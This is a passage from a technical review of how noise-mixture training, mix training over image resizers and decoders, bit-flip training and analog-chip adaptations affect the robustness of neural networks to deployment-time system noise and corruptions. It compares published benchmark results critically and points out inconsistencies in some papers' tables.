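The result shows that a network under extreme noise gives up information about how images within a class vary. Class averages work well for centred digits, whose shapes vary little. Photographs of dogs differ in pose, background and colour, and their average is close to a brown smear, so a centroid classifier would probably do badly on ImageNet. Tahmassebpur and colleagues limit their claim of robustness to datasets whose class averages are informative.

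They also varied the noise in the test pictures on MNIST. For each test level, training at a similar level worked best. To choose a training level when the test level is unknown, they averaged accuracy over all test levels from 0 to 1, and training with p ≈ 0.65 did best. That average gives nearly unrecognisable pictures as much weight as clean ones, which would not suit most products. Every training picture was also noisy, so the result doesn't show how much noise to use in a mixture that includes clean data.

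### Does a larger model lose less?

A larger network may have room for both the faint features that are reliable on clean pictures and the sturdier ones needed for noisy pictures, but the evidence is indirect. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy when noise filled half of each batch, and Wiemann and colleagues' ResNet-50 and ViT lost none. The small ResNet-18 also lost little with salt-and-pepper noise, but it lost a good deal with strong blur. These experiments differ in dataset, pretraining and noise as well as size, and none compares several sizes of the same network on the same mixture.

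Theory gives no simple answer either. According to Lin and colleagues, augmentation is riskier in linear regression when the model has more parameters than examples, though much of the harm disappears in classification. Extra capacity should hardly matter under very heavy noise, because Tahmassebpur and colleagues find the same centroid rule in wide networks of any depth. If a larger network protects clean accuracy, it probably does so at moderate noise levels, where it can still learn to treat clean and noisy images differently.

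## Does training across decoders, resizers and faulty hardware prevent losses at deployment?

Natural corruptions are hard to list in advance, but a developer can often list the programs and chips that will run a model. Training on all of them works well. In the main experiment on image resizers, it removed most of the accuracy loss from switching resizers and lowered accuracy with the usual resizer by less than half a point. But every resizer in the test was also in the training mixture. The best evidence on unseen system noise comes from research on faulty memory, where training on random faults helped on other chips but training on one fixed pattern of faults did not.

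### How correct programs produce different pixels

A JPEG file stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as the strengths F(k, l) of 64 wave patterns. To recover the pixel in row m and column n of a block, the decoder adds up the waves with the inverse cosine transform:

f(m, n) = sum over k and l of α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)πk/16] cos[(2n + 1)πl/16]

Here k and l run from 0 to 7, and α is a scaling constant. Some libraries use fast approximations that round intermediate results differently. If one library computes a brightness of 117.499 and another computes 117.501, the first stores 117 and the second stores 118, because pixels take whole numbers from 0 to 255. Neither result is an error.

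Resizers can differ from each other much more than decoders do. Suppose a resizer shrinks a row of four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 to a single pixel. The nearest-neighbour method copies one of the two middle pixels, which gives 0.1 or 0.9 depending on how the program breaks the tie. Interpolating between the two middle pixels gives 0.5, and averaging all four gives 0.3. OpenCV's bilinear method always interpolates between the nearest pixels, however much the picture shrinks. Pillow's bilinear method takes a weighted average over a window that widens as the picture shrinks, so its results are smoother. The two libraries' bicubic methods differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues say that system noise changes brightness by at most one level, but this can hold only for decoders, because one of their resizers turned a pattern all black and another turned the same pattern all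 white.

Colour conversion is a third source of differences. Many video decoders and AI chips store a pixel as one brightness value Y and two colour values U and V. *SysNoise* gives the standard formulas, of which the first is

Y = round(0.257R + 0.504G + 0.098B) + 16

A pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 becomes Y = 123, U = 91 and V = 175. Converting it back gives 200, 101 and 50, so rounding has changed green by one. The compact NV12 format loses more, because each square of four pixels shares one pair of colour values, which blurs colour at the edges of objects.

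### How the chip changes the computation

Two chips can also process identical pixels differently. A max-pooling layer shrinks a grid of intermediate results by keeping the largest value in each small window. The width of the new grid is

(W − K + 2P)/S + 1

where W is the old width, K the width of the window, P the padding at each edge and S the step between windows. In a ResNet-50 these are 112, 3, 1 and 2, which gives 56.5, and the software has to round. A network trained with rounding down always works with a 56-by-56 grid. A chip that rounds up produces a 57-by-57 grid, with an extra row at the bottom and an extra column on the right.

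The extra row also enlarges the grids in later layers. Applying the same kind of formula to each layer gives a final grid of 8 by 8 instead of 7 by 7. The network averages this grid to make its prediction, so 15 of the 64 positions in the average didn't exist during training.

Number formats change the computation at every layer. An 8-bit format stores a value x as a whole number q between −128 and 127:

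q = round(x/s) + z, and the chip recovers x ≈ s · (q − z)

The scale s and the offset z fit the format to the range of values in a layer. If that range is about −6.4 to 6.4, s is 0.05 and each value can be off by up to 0.025. A 16-bit floating-point format keeps about three significant digits and does almost no harm.

### How large the losses are

*SysNoise* trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images prepared with DALI, NVIDIA's data-loading library. The model reached 76.39% accuracy with that pipeline. *SysNoise* then changed the pipeline without retraining the model.

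| Change at deployment | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Another decoder | 0.98 |
| Another resizer, average | 0.75 |
| Another resizer, worst | 1.69 |
| Conversion to YUV and back | 0.09 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 |
| Pooling that rounds up | 1.24 |
| All together | 3.95 |

A loss of almost four points is more than the difference between this ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-34. It is also close to the sum of the individual losses with the worst resizer, which is 4.06 points. However, the changes interacted. When the researchers combined them one by one, 8-bit numbers increased the loss by 1.09 points, although they caused almost no loss alone, while the losses from preprocessing partly overlapped.

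Smaller networks tend to lose more accuracy. MCUNet, a network for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.3 points from a change of resizer and 10.0 from all the changes combined, while the much larger EfficientNet-B4 lost 2.3. However, ResNet-101 lost more than the smaller ResNet-50 in the combined test. Vision transformers are sensitive to different changes. ViT-Base, the largest in the benchmark, lost 0.9 points from colour conversion and 1.1 from using 8-bit numbers, which hardly affected ResNet-50.

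Object detectors lost the most. They have to locate objects as well as name them, and their score, mean average precision, depends on how well their boxes fit. A Faster R-CNN detector built on ResNet-50 fell 10.7 points from 37.4 in the combined test. Rounding up in the pooling layer lowered the score by 3.1 points. Hardware vendors also disagree on whether to subtract one pixel when they compute a box's far corner, and this difference lowered it by 2.4. A different decoder lowered it by only 0.02, so which pipeline step a developer should focus on depends on the task.

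### Mix training

Wang and colleagues introduced mix training, which applies noise-mixture training to decoders and resizers. At each step, the program picks a decoder or resizer at random from a fixed set, loads images prepared with it, and updates the network in the usual way. They prepare the images in advance, so a training step needs no more computation than before, but each version of ImageNet takes up disk space.

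They trained seven ResNet-50s, six with one resizer each and one with a mix of all six, and tested each network on all six resizers. The table summarises their results. The last column is the average over the five resizers that a network did not train on.

| Trained with (accuracy in %) | Pillow bilinear (default) | Average of six | Worst of six | Average of five unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57 | 74.46 | 72.09 | 74.04 |
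| Pillow bicubic | 76.31 | 74.85 | 72.83 | 74.50 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 75.74 | 74.87 | 75.69 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.82 | 75.83 | 74.82 | 75.77 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.84 | 75.99 | 75.25 | 75.85 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 76.19 | 74.84 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| All six | 76.15 | 76.16 | 75.79 | – |

Compared with training on the default resizer alone, training on the mixture raises the worst accuracy across the six resizers from 72.09% to 75.79% and lowers accuracy with the default by 0.42 points. For a developer who doesn't know which resizer a phone will use, the gain is well worth the drop. Wang and colleagues describe it as free, which is a slight exaggeration. The drop is about twice the sampling error of a single accuracy on 50,000 pictures, so it may well be real, though they report no repeated runs that would settle it.

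The mixture row contains no unseen resizer. Neither paper reports testing the mix-trained network on the other five resizing methods in the *SysNoise* benchmark (Pillow's box, Hamming and Lanczos, and OpenCV's area and Lanczos). That test would have shown whether the network had learned to tolerate resizing in general or only the six versions it was trained on.

### Transfer from a single resizer

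The single-resizer rows give some idea of how well a network handles resizers it wasn't trained on. A network trained only with OpenCV's bilinear method averages 75.99% over the six methods, against 76.16% for one trained on the mixture. The default network does worst on the two nearest-neighbour methods, averaging 72.1%. The OpenCV bilinear network averages 75.3% on them without having trained on either, and the mixture network, which trained on both, averages 75.8%. Training with a single, different resizer therefore gives about 85% of the mixture's gain on these two methods.

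The similarity account from earlier in the report explains this well. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods produce smooth pictures, nearest-neighbour methods produce jagged ones, and OpenCV's bilinear method falls in between. Training on smooth pictures loses more than four points on jagged ones, while the loss in the other direction is less than two. A developer who can train with only one resizer, and wants the model to cope with unknown ones, should therefore avoid the smoothest. However, training with OpenCV's bilinear method loses 0.7 points with the default resizer, which is more than the mixture loses.

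The results for the network trained with OpenCV's bicubic method are odd. Networks usually do best, or nearly so, with the resizer they trained on, but this one scores only 74.8% on its own resizer, while the network trained with OpenCV's bilinear method scores 76.4% there. Its six results are also within 0.16 points of those for the network trained with Pillow's bicubic method, as two runs of the same training might be. A mix-up of the two libraries in training would explain both facts. If the same mix-up affected the network trained on the mixture, its 76.3% on OpenCV's bicubic method would be a good result on an unseen resizer, but nothing in the two papers confirms this.

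Both papers also understate the benefit of mix training, because they compare it with networks that are more stable than those trained with the default resizer or decoder. They report that it lowers the standard deviation across resizers from 0.463 to 0.270, but 0.463 is the figure for the network trained with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, the most stable of the single-resizer networks. The network trained with the default resizer has a standard deviation of 2.02. Across decoders, they report a fall from 0.36, the figure for the network trained with FFmpeg, to 0.065. The network trained with the default Pillow decoder has a standard deviation of 0.645.

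### How much does the decoder matter?

The decoder results are harder to trust because the tables in the 2021 paper are inconsistent. In the mix-training experiment, a network trained with Pillow's decoder scores 76.43% with both Pillow and OpenCV but 75.31% with FFmpeg. Training on a mix of the three decoders raises the FFmpeg score to 76.41% without lowering the other two scores. But in the paper's test of existing networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores between 77.38 and 77.41% with all three decoders, so using FFmpeg makes almost no difference.

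The networks in that test may not have been trained as Wang and colleagues describe. They say that Pillow prepared the training pictures, yet all 13 networks score highest with DALI. The four MobileNetV2s, a family of small networks for phones, have exactly the same accuracies with DALI as the MobileNetV2s that *SysNoise* lists as trained with DALI. DALI probably prepared the training data for at least some of these networks. This would also explain why the ResNet-50 in the first section did better with OpenCV's bilinear resizer than with Pillow's, which was supposedly used in its training.

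Even so, DALI can't account for the disagreement about FFmpeg. The paper's adversarial-training experiment includes another ordinary ResNet-50, which scores lower with DALI (75.0%) than with Pillow (75.6%), so Pillow or something like it probably prepared its data. It also scores 75.6% with FFmpeg. The disagreement could come from a different version or setting of FFmpeg in the mix-training experiment. The FFmpeg figures are also in doubt because an appendix to *SysNoise* reports the same accuracies, 75.310% and 75.368%, for a learned decoder (a neural network that decompresses pictures). One of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

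The decoder gain of 1.1 points therefore depends on a column of doubtful figures. The resizer gain is larger and, apart from the odd bicubic row, has no such problem. Mix training, as both papers describe it, also leaves out pooling and number formats. A developer who knows the target chip can avoid the pooling loss by training with that chip's rounding rule. The developer can also simulate 8-bit rounding during training, which *SysNoise* mentions as an established remedy.

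### Training on random memory faults

Faulty memory can change a weight completely, unlike rounding to 8 bits, which moves each weight by a small, predictable amount. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studied chips that run at a reduced voltage to save energy. Power falls with the square of the voltage, but below a certain voltage some memory cells start to flip their bits, and the number of flips rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Running the memory with 1% of its bits wrong would save about 30% of its energy.

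Flipping the most significant bit of a weight shifts it by half of the available range. At a flip rate of 1%, the errors have slightly more energy than the weights themselves, while ordinary 8-bit rounding errors have less than 1/2,000 of the weights' energy.

The researchers' training objective closely resembles the one at the start of the report, with λ = ½. The difference is that the perturbation changes the weights θ and leaves the picture alone:

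minimise over θ: E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ℓ(θ̃; x, y) ]

Here θ̃ is a copy of θ in which each bit flips with probability p. At every step, the program draws a new set of flips, computes one gradient with the clean weights and one with the faulty weights, and uses both to update the clean weights. Flips early in training can prevent a network from learning anything, so the program introduces them only after the ordinary loss falls below a threshold.

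Stutz and colleagues combine this with weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a narrow range. The explanation for its benefit is that a classifier needs large outputs to be confident, and with small weights it can get them only by adding up many, so each weight matters less. Shrinking all weights together would not help by itself, since the errors caused by flips would shrink in proportion. The explanation is supported by a test with label smoothing, which reduces the confidence a network needs during training. Label smoothing raised the error of a clipped network at a 1% flip rate from 13.1 to 29.4%.

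These are their results for CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, averaged over 50 random sets of flips. All four networks use a quantisation scheme the researchers designed to limit damage from flips, and the last three use a separate clipping range for each layer.

| Training (error in %) | No flips | 0.5% of bits | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 4.3 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| Clipping | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
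| Clipping, 0.1% flips in training | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Clipping, 1% flips in training | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from clipping. At a flip rate of 1%, clipping cuts the error by 25 points, and adding flips to the training cuts it by less than one more. The comparison somewhat overstates clipping's advantage because clipping is added first, and random flips alone might achieve much of the same reduction. Still, a developer who tested only the first and last rows would give the noise far too much credit. The flips do help at rates the network has not trained on, which is a first-degree test. Training with 0.1% of bits flipped lowers the error even at a rate 15 times as high.

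### Other chips and other kinds of fault

Earlier methods measured which memory cells fail on one particular chip and trained the network with exactly those errors. Stutz and colleagues simulated this approach by training a network with a fixed set of flips covering 2.5% of the bits. The network had an error of 7.9% when tested with the same flips. They then tested it with a subset of those flips covering 1% of the bits, as would happen if the same chip ran at a slightly higher voltage. The error rose to 14.1%, even though fewer bits were flipped.

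This is probably because the network had come to depend on the faults. A flip that occurs at every training step is effectively part of the weight, so correcting it changes the network. Clipping reduced this problem, but the clipped network still had an error of 61.6% on new random flips at the 2.5% rate.

Training on random bit flips transferred much better. Stutz and colleagues tested networks trained at flip rates of 1.5 and 2% against error patterns measured on two real chips. The first chip's errors were scattered roughly at random. The second chip's errors lined up along columns and turned zeros into ones more often than the reverse, and the training had imitated neither of these features.

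| Training (error in %) | Chip 1, 0.86% | Chip 1, 2.75% | Chip 2, 0.14% | Chip 2, 1.08% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% flips, one clipping range | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 2% flips, clipping by layer | 6.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

These are second-degree tests on the five-degree scale, since the faults are still flipped bits in the weights but follow a new pattern. The second chip causes about as much error at a rate of 1.08% as the first does at 2.75%, so the unfamiliar pattern does more damage per flip. But the comparison doesn't include a network with clipping alone, which, judging by the previous table, would probably also have done quite well. The chip results therefore show that the whole recipe transfers, but not how much of that is due to the random flips.

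Training with bit flips only in a network's weights gave almost no protection against flipped bits in the input picture. With 0.5% of the picture's bits flipped, a clipped network had an error of 22.8%, and one that had also trained with flipped weights had an error of 22.4%. Adding just 0.1% of input flips to the training lowered the error to 9.1% but raised the error on clean pictures from 4.6% to 5.5%. Training with flips in the weights, the input and the intermediate results together raised the error on clean pictures to 9.2%, about twice the original level, so training against every kind of fault can add more error than the faults would.

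### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker who can disturb a chip's memory might flip chosen bits instead of random ones. Stutz and colleagues built such an attack, which follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, as projected gradient descent does for pixels. The attack can flip at most one bit per weight and up to a set number of bits in total. They also trained a network against a version of this attack. The table gives the worst error they found on CIFAR-10 over 80 attempts with different starting points and settings.

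| Training (error in %) | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 20.5 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| Clipping and random flips | 14.7 | 33.9 | 80.4 |
| Clipping and adversarial flips | 15.2 | 26.2 | 77.4 |

In this fifth-degree test, training on random bit flips does surprisingly well, matching training against the attack itself at 160 flips. This is probably because it uses so many flips. The network has 5.5 million 8-bit weights, so a training rate of 2% flips about 880,000 bits at every step, whereas the attacker flips a few hundred. But the attacker chooses its flips well, which makes up for most of that difference. With 640 flips, the network is wrong four times out of five.

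The result also depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, training with random flips raised the clean error from 37.4% to 42.3% and made the network slightly worse than clipping alone against 80 adversarial flips, though better against 160. On MNIST, training against the attack was far more effective than training with random flips once the attacker could make 160 flips.

### Analog chips

Analog chips make errors even when nothing is broken. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and apply the inputs as voltages. Each cell passes a current proportional to weight times input, and the currents in a column add up to the weighted sum that the layer computes. Keeping the weights in place saves energy, and system studies project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used graphics processor, for models that fit on the chip. Karfakis and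 Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, cite these projections and describe three places where errors arise. The converter that turns numbers into voltages has limited precision. The cells add errors because programming them is inexact, reading them is noisy, and their conductance drifts over hours and days. The converter that measures the final current rounds small values and cuts off large ones.

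For the cells, the error in a layer's output is

e = s · ΔG · u

where u is the input, ΔG is the disturbance of the conductances, and s is the factor that translates conductance into weight. The largest weight in the array determines s, because it has to fit within the range of a cell. One extreme weight therefore makes the errors larger for all the others. This may be part of the reason why training that evens out the weights, like the clipping used against bit flips, is also useful here.

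Noise-aware training simulates such errors in the forward pass so that the network learns weights that tolerate them. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), running the forward pass on the chip itself is the most accurate way to expose a network to all the imperfections of a particular analog chip. But chips differ because of manufacturing tolerances, so the developer has to retrain for each one. Developers can instead train with a software model of the chip's errors built from measurements, which takes fewer resources but is only as accurate as the measurements. The same choice arises between fixed and random bit flips. Training on a fixed pattern in digital memory transferred poorly, so a network trained on one analog chip may also do poorly on another.

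Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, adapted two language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, in this way. They report that under analog noise the adapted models perform about as well as models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values on digital hardware. They also found that the adapted models work on low-precision digital chips, though this transfer is modest because rounding disturbs the weights in much the same way as analog noise does.

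The adaptation takes billions of words or word fragments of training text, and Karfakis and Gupta asked whether it is necessary. Their method changes how the chip represents a layer and trains nothing. It multiplies the weight matrix W by a rotation matrix R before storing it, and undoes the rotation digitally afterwards:

Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

On perfect hardware, the rotation leaves the answer unchanged. On an analog chip, it spreads out extreme weights. For example, a column of weights 8, 0, 0, 0 can become 4, 4, 4, 4, which halves both the largest weight and the factor s. The full method also rotates the inputs and subtracts their average beforehand. The table compares it with published results for noise-aware training on simulated chips. PCM and ReRAM are two kinds of memory cell.

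| Accuracy (%) | Unmodified | Noise-aware training | Rotation, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PCM | 61.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50, ReRAM | 58.1 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-18, PCM | 56.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-18, ReRAM | 44.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

Noise-aware training gains 7 to 20 points, but the rotation achieves nearly all of that gain on the image classifiers, about four-fifths of it on Phi-3-mini and 70% on Llama-3.2-1B. Karfakis and Gupta took the noise-aware figures from the original papers and reproduced the settings themselves, so differences of a point mean little. The larger gap on Llama-3.2-1B suggests that training still matters for small language models. As with weight clipping, much of the robustness that researchers credit to noise can come from a better set of weights.

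Drift tests a calibrated network under conditions that the calibration did not include. Karfakis and Gupta set up their simulated chips one second after programming and read them up to five days later. With the rotation, the image classifiers lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy. An older method, AdaBS, adjusts a network's normalisation layers to match the chip's measured behaviour. When calibrated only once, at one second, it left a ResNet-50 with 7.2% accuracy on PCM after five days. Adjusting the network to a chip's state at one moment failed when that state changed, much as adjusting to the fixed pattern of bit flips did.

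Work on language models in 2026 is still mostly in simulation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies covered only language models with about one to three billion parameters. Karfakis and Gupta include Phi-4, which has 14 billion. On ReRAM with 6-bit output converters, its average accuracy on four benchmarks falls from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing, and the rotation restores it to 72.2%. Analog noise also distorts which parts of the input a transformer attends to, so *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds attention distillation to noise-aware training.

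*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) trains Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B on simulated analog hardware. It keeps the pretrained weights frozen and trains only small additional matrices, a technique called LoRA. Training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs of the analog computation in both the forward and the backward pass, so the noise also disturbs the gradients.

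## Does training on natural corruptions protect against system noise, or the reverse?

In published tests, training on natural corruptions helped against system noise from decoders and pooling, but not from resizers and number formats. Adversarial training has produced contradictory results, probably because the papers compared it with different baselines. There is only indirect evidence on whether training on system noise protects against natural corruptions.

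### AugMix and its relatives

*SysNoise* trained ResNet-50s with the standard recipe, AugMix, DeepAugment, APR-SP, and DeepAugment combined with either AugMix or APR-SP. APR-SP alters the strengths of an image's component waves so that the network relies more on their positions, which carry much of the image's structure. The augmentation methods reduced the accuracy lost when the decoder or pooling rule changed, but increased the loss when the resizer or number format changed. No method helped with all five kinds of system noise tested.

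The failure on number formats may not matter much, because an ordinary ResNet-50 loses only 0.06 points with 8-bit numbers, which left almost no room for improvement. Resizers matter more, since the worst of them lowers accuracy by 1.69 points. But a developer can't tell from the drop alone which network is more accurate after the change. AugMix raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points in Rusak and colleagues' comparison, and a network with that advantage could lose one point more than an ordinary network to a resizer and still be more accurate.

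Tang and colleagues also found that AugMix helps with one class of noise and hurts with the other. It raised the ImageNet-C score of a ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3. The score of Mixer-B/16, a network that combines image patches without convolutions or attention, rose from 26.6 to 40.3. Yet AugMix lowered robustness to system noise, while Mixup raised it. (Mixup changes the labels, so it isn't noise-mixture training.)

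This agrees with *SysNoise* more than it seems to. Tang and colleagues measure how much accuracy varies across combinations of decoder and resizer, and most of that variation comes from the resizer. For the 13 ordinary networks in Wang and colleagues' architecture test, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.02 points or less over three decoders, but 0.47 to 0.87 points over six resizers. AugMix could therefore make a network's accuracy vary less across decoders and still get a worse score on Tang and colleagues' measure.

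Neither comparison includes training on plain Gaussian noise, which might do better on resizers. Nearest-neighbour resizing produces jagged images that look a little like pixelated ones, and training on Gaussian noise made Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 ten points more accurate on pixelated images.

Other results from Tang and colleagues suggest that robustness to natural corruptions and robustness to system noise depend on different things. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, raised the ImageNet-C score of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 29.9 to 50.2 and that of a ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 42.7, but it made both models less robust to system noise. The researchers also sampled 600 smaller networks from three large ones. The larger of these 600 were more robust to natural corruptions, but size had no clear effect on robustness to system noise. In families designed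 by hand, larger networks usually did better on both.

### Adversarial training and resizers

Adversarial training targets neither system noise nor natural corruptions, but all three benchmarks tested it on system noise, and their results conflict. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained against attacks of various sizes. In the table, L2 limits apply to the whole change to an image, and L∞ limits apply to the change in any single pixel value. The averages and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's individual accuracies.

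| Trained against | Default resizer (%) | Average of six (%) | Worst of six (%) | Spread | Decoder loss from DALI | Resizer loss from DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 2.27 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| L2, 0.05 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 1.63 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| L∞, 0.5/255 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 1.07 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

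Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more robust to resizing, because the spread in accuracy shrinks as the attacks used in training get stronger. With the strongest adversarial training, the spread fell from 2.27 to 0.42, but lower accuracy accounts for a little over a third of that change. Reducing every accuracy in the same proportion would have brought the spread down to about 1.6. The rest is a real gain in stability, although accuracy with the default resizer fell by more than 22 points.

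Mild adversarial training is more useful. With an L2 limit of 0.05, it raised accuracy with the worst resizer by 1.1 points and lowered accuracy with the default resizer by 0.4 points. In the same paper, mix training lowered default accuracy by about the same amount but raised accuracy with the worst resizer by 3.7 points, so training on resizers is the better choice for a developer concerned about them.

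Wang and colleagues and *SysNoise* both describe the benefit as a fall in spread from 1.07 to 0.42, but the 1.07 is for a network that had already been adversarially trained at 0.5/255. Measured from the ordinary network, the fall in spread and the accompanying loss of accuracy are both larger.

### Why the three benchmarks disagree

*SysNoise* trained its own ResNet-50 and a RegNetX-3.2G, another convolutional network, to resist adversarial attacks. These networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones on 80% of the types of system noise, and the difference was marked for noise from decoders and resizers.

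The choice of reference point could explain much of this. *SysNoise* measures losses relative to a network's accuracy with the DALI library, and the last two columns of the table do the same for Wang and colleagues' networks. By this measure, the strongest adversarial training increases the decoder loss by 2.3 points and leaves the average resizer loss unchanged, although it reduces the spread across resizers by four-fifths.

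Yet each of these networks' accuracy differs by no more than 0.03 points between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. The ordinary network scores lower with DALI than with Pillow, while the strongly trained one scores higher with DALI. The apparent harm is therefore a change in how accuracy with DALI compares with accuracy with the other libraries, and a developer who never uses DALI would not notice it. This can't fully explain the results of *SysNoise*, which trained its networks with DALI and found clearly worse resizer losses.

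Wang and colleagues make the opposite mistake about decoders. They found that adversarial training brought no improvement, and infer that decoder noise lies outside the small changes such training covers. But the ordinary network's accuracy already varied by at most about 0.02 points across the three decoders, so there was nothing to improve. A difference of one brightness level between decoders is also well within a limit of 8/255.

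Tang and colleagues measure a spread, as Wang and colleagues do, but still find that adversarial training makes convolutional networks less robust to system noise. Tang and colleagues' ordinary networks may already have had a smaller spread. Wang and colleagues' architecture test includes another ordinary ResNet-50, with a spread of only 0.55 and an accuracy of 76.7% with its worst resizer. Compared with that network, adversarial training at 2/255 doesn't improve the spread and lowers accuracy by nine points. Differences between two ordinary training runs can evidently matter more than adversarial training.

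### Vision transformers

Transformers and Mixers benefited from adversarial training in Tang and colleagues' tests. When every training picture was adversarial, ViT-B/16 became slightly more robust to both natural corruptions and system noise, but its clean accuracy fell from 66.6 to 60.1%. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3 to 57.8%. The researchers then paired each adversarial picture with its clean original. They used the "shared recipe" below for all architectures. The "stronger recipe" is designed for transformers and includes Mixup and AutoAugment.

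| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score | Spread on ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, shared recipe | 66.7 | 30.0 | 0.65 |
| with half adversarial pictures | 70.0 | 42.3 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16, stronger recipe | 75.1 | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| with half adversarial pictures | 74.7 | 48.5 | 0.38 |
| Mixer-B/16, shared recipe | 62.6 | 26.6 | 0.62 |
| with half adversarial pictures | 68.3 | 38.4 | 0.41 |

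Adding adversarial pictures to the shared recipe shrinks the spread and raises clean accuracy, so lower accuracy can't explain the smaller spread. But the stronger recipe reduces the spread nearly as much without any adversarial pictures, and it raises clean accuracy by 8.5 points. Adding adversarial pictures to that recipe reduces the spread only from 0.41 to 0.38, though the attacks were much weaker, limited to 0.5/255 instead of 16/255. The shared recipe probably left the transformers poorly trained, and several kinds of extra variation could have helped.

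The stronger recipe is also the best sign that ordinary augmentation can help with both system noise and natural corruptions. It raised the ImageNet-C score by 11.5 and cut the spread by more than a third. But the recipe changes many things at once and produces a much better classifier, so the result doesn't show that tolerance of natural corruptions in itself made the model less sensitive to the choice of resizer.

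### Adapting the model during use

TENT keeps adjusting a network after deployment to make its predictions on incoming pictures more confident. It had set a record on ImageNet-C, and *SysNoise* tested whether it also helps with system noise. TENT made almost all the results worse, with a ResNet-50's average loss rising from 0.75 to 4.67 points for resizers and from 0.98 to 4.81 for decoders.

These losses are relative to the network's accuracy before any adaptation, and *SysNoise* reports no test of TENT on unchanged pictures. Colour conversion comes close to one, because without TENT it lowers this network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. With TENT the loss is 3.78 points, so TENT itself probably accounts for about 3.7. Subtracting that from the other losses leaves about 1.0 point for resizers and 1.1 for decoders, close to the losses without TENT. TENT therefore seems to lower the ResNet-50's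 accuracy generally, with little effect on how much system noise lowers it.

The same subtraction doesn't work for every network. A MobileNetV2 lost 0.8 points with TENT after colour conversion but 5.6 after the decoder was changed. *SysNoise* suggests that system noise is too small a shift to be worth adapting to, and one result supports this. TENT reduced the worst loss for MCUNet, the network most sensitive to resizers, from 9.3 to 6.2 points.

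### From system noise to natural corruptions

Neither paper on mix training reports how its networks perform on ImageNet-C. Evaluating them on it would be the most direct test of whether training on system noise protects against natural corruptions, and it would require no new training.

The closest published evidence concerns number formats. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained with simulated low-precision numbers so that their weights could adapt to the rounding. It covered three such training methods, four architectures and four levels of precision on ImageNet. The low-precision networks were more vulnerable than full-precision ones to natural corruptions and to other system noise, and using fewer bits generally made them more vulnerable. Impulse noise and frosted glass were the most damaging corruptions, and nearest-neighbour resizing was the most damaging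 of the resizers and decoders.

Training with rounding therefore gave no visible protection against other perturbations. But these networks also ran at low precision in the test, which removes information from every layer. The training could have improved robustness a little while the rounding at test time reduced it by more. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same weights at full precision.

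Dropout gives a more encouraging hint. It switches off random units during training, disturbing the computation but not the image, much like a random hardware fault. Tang and colleagues found that it raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 40.5 and made the network more robust to system noise. In convolutional networks, its effect on both kinds of robustness was unclear. As with the adversarial images, dropout may have helped mainly by stopping a poorly trained transformer from overfitting.

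*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early paper on ImageNet-C, notes that bit errors can cause impulse noise, so the two classes overlap. A network trained on impulse noise might therefore tolerate faults in the memory that stores the image. It would be less likely to tolerate faults in its weights, since Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to bit errors in weights gave almost no robustness to bit errors in images.

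### An experiment that would settle the question

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains on both classes together and holds out whole types of each. Even recent work on noise training tends to stay within one class. For example, Wiemann and colleagues tested their 2026 method on simulated corruptions and artistic renditions, but not on decoders or resizers.

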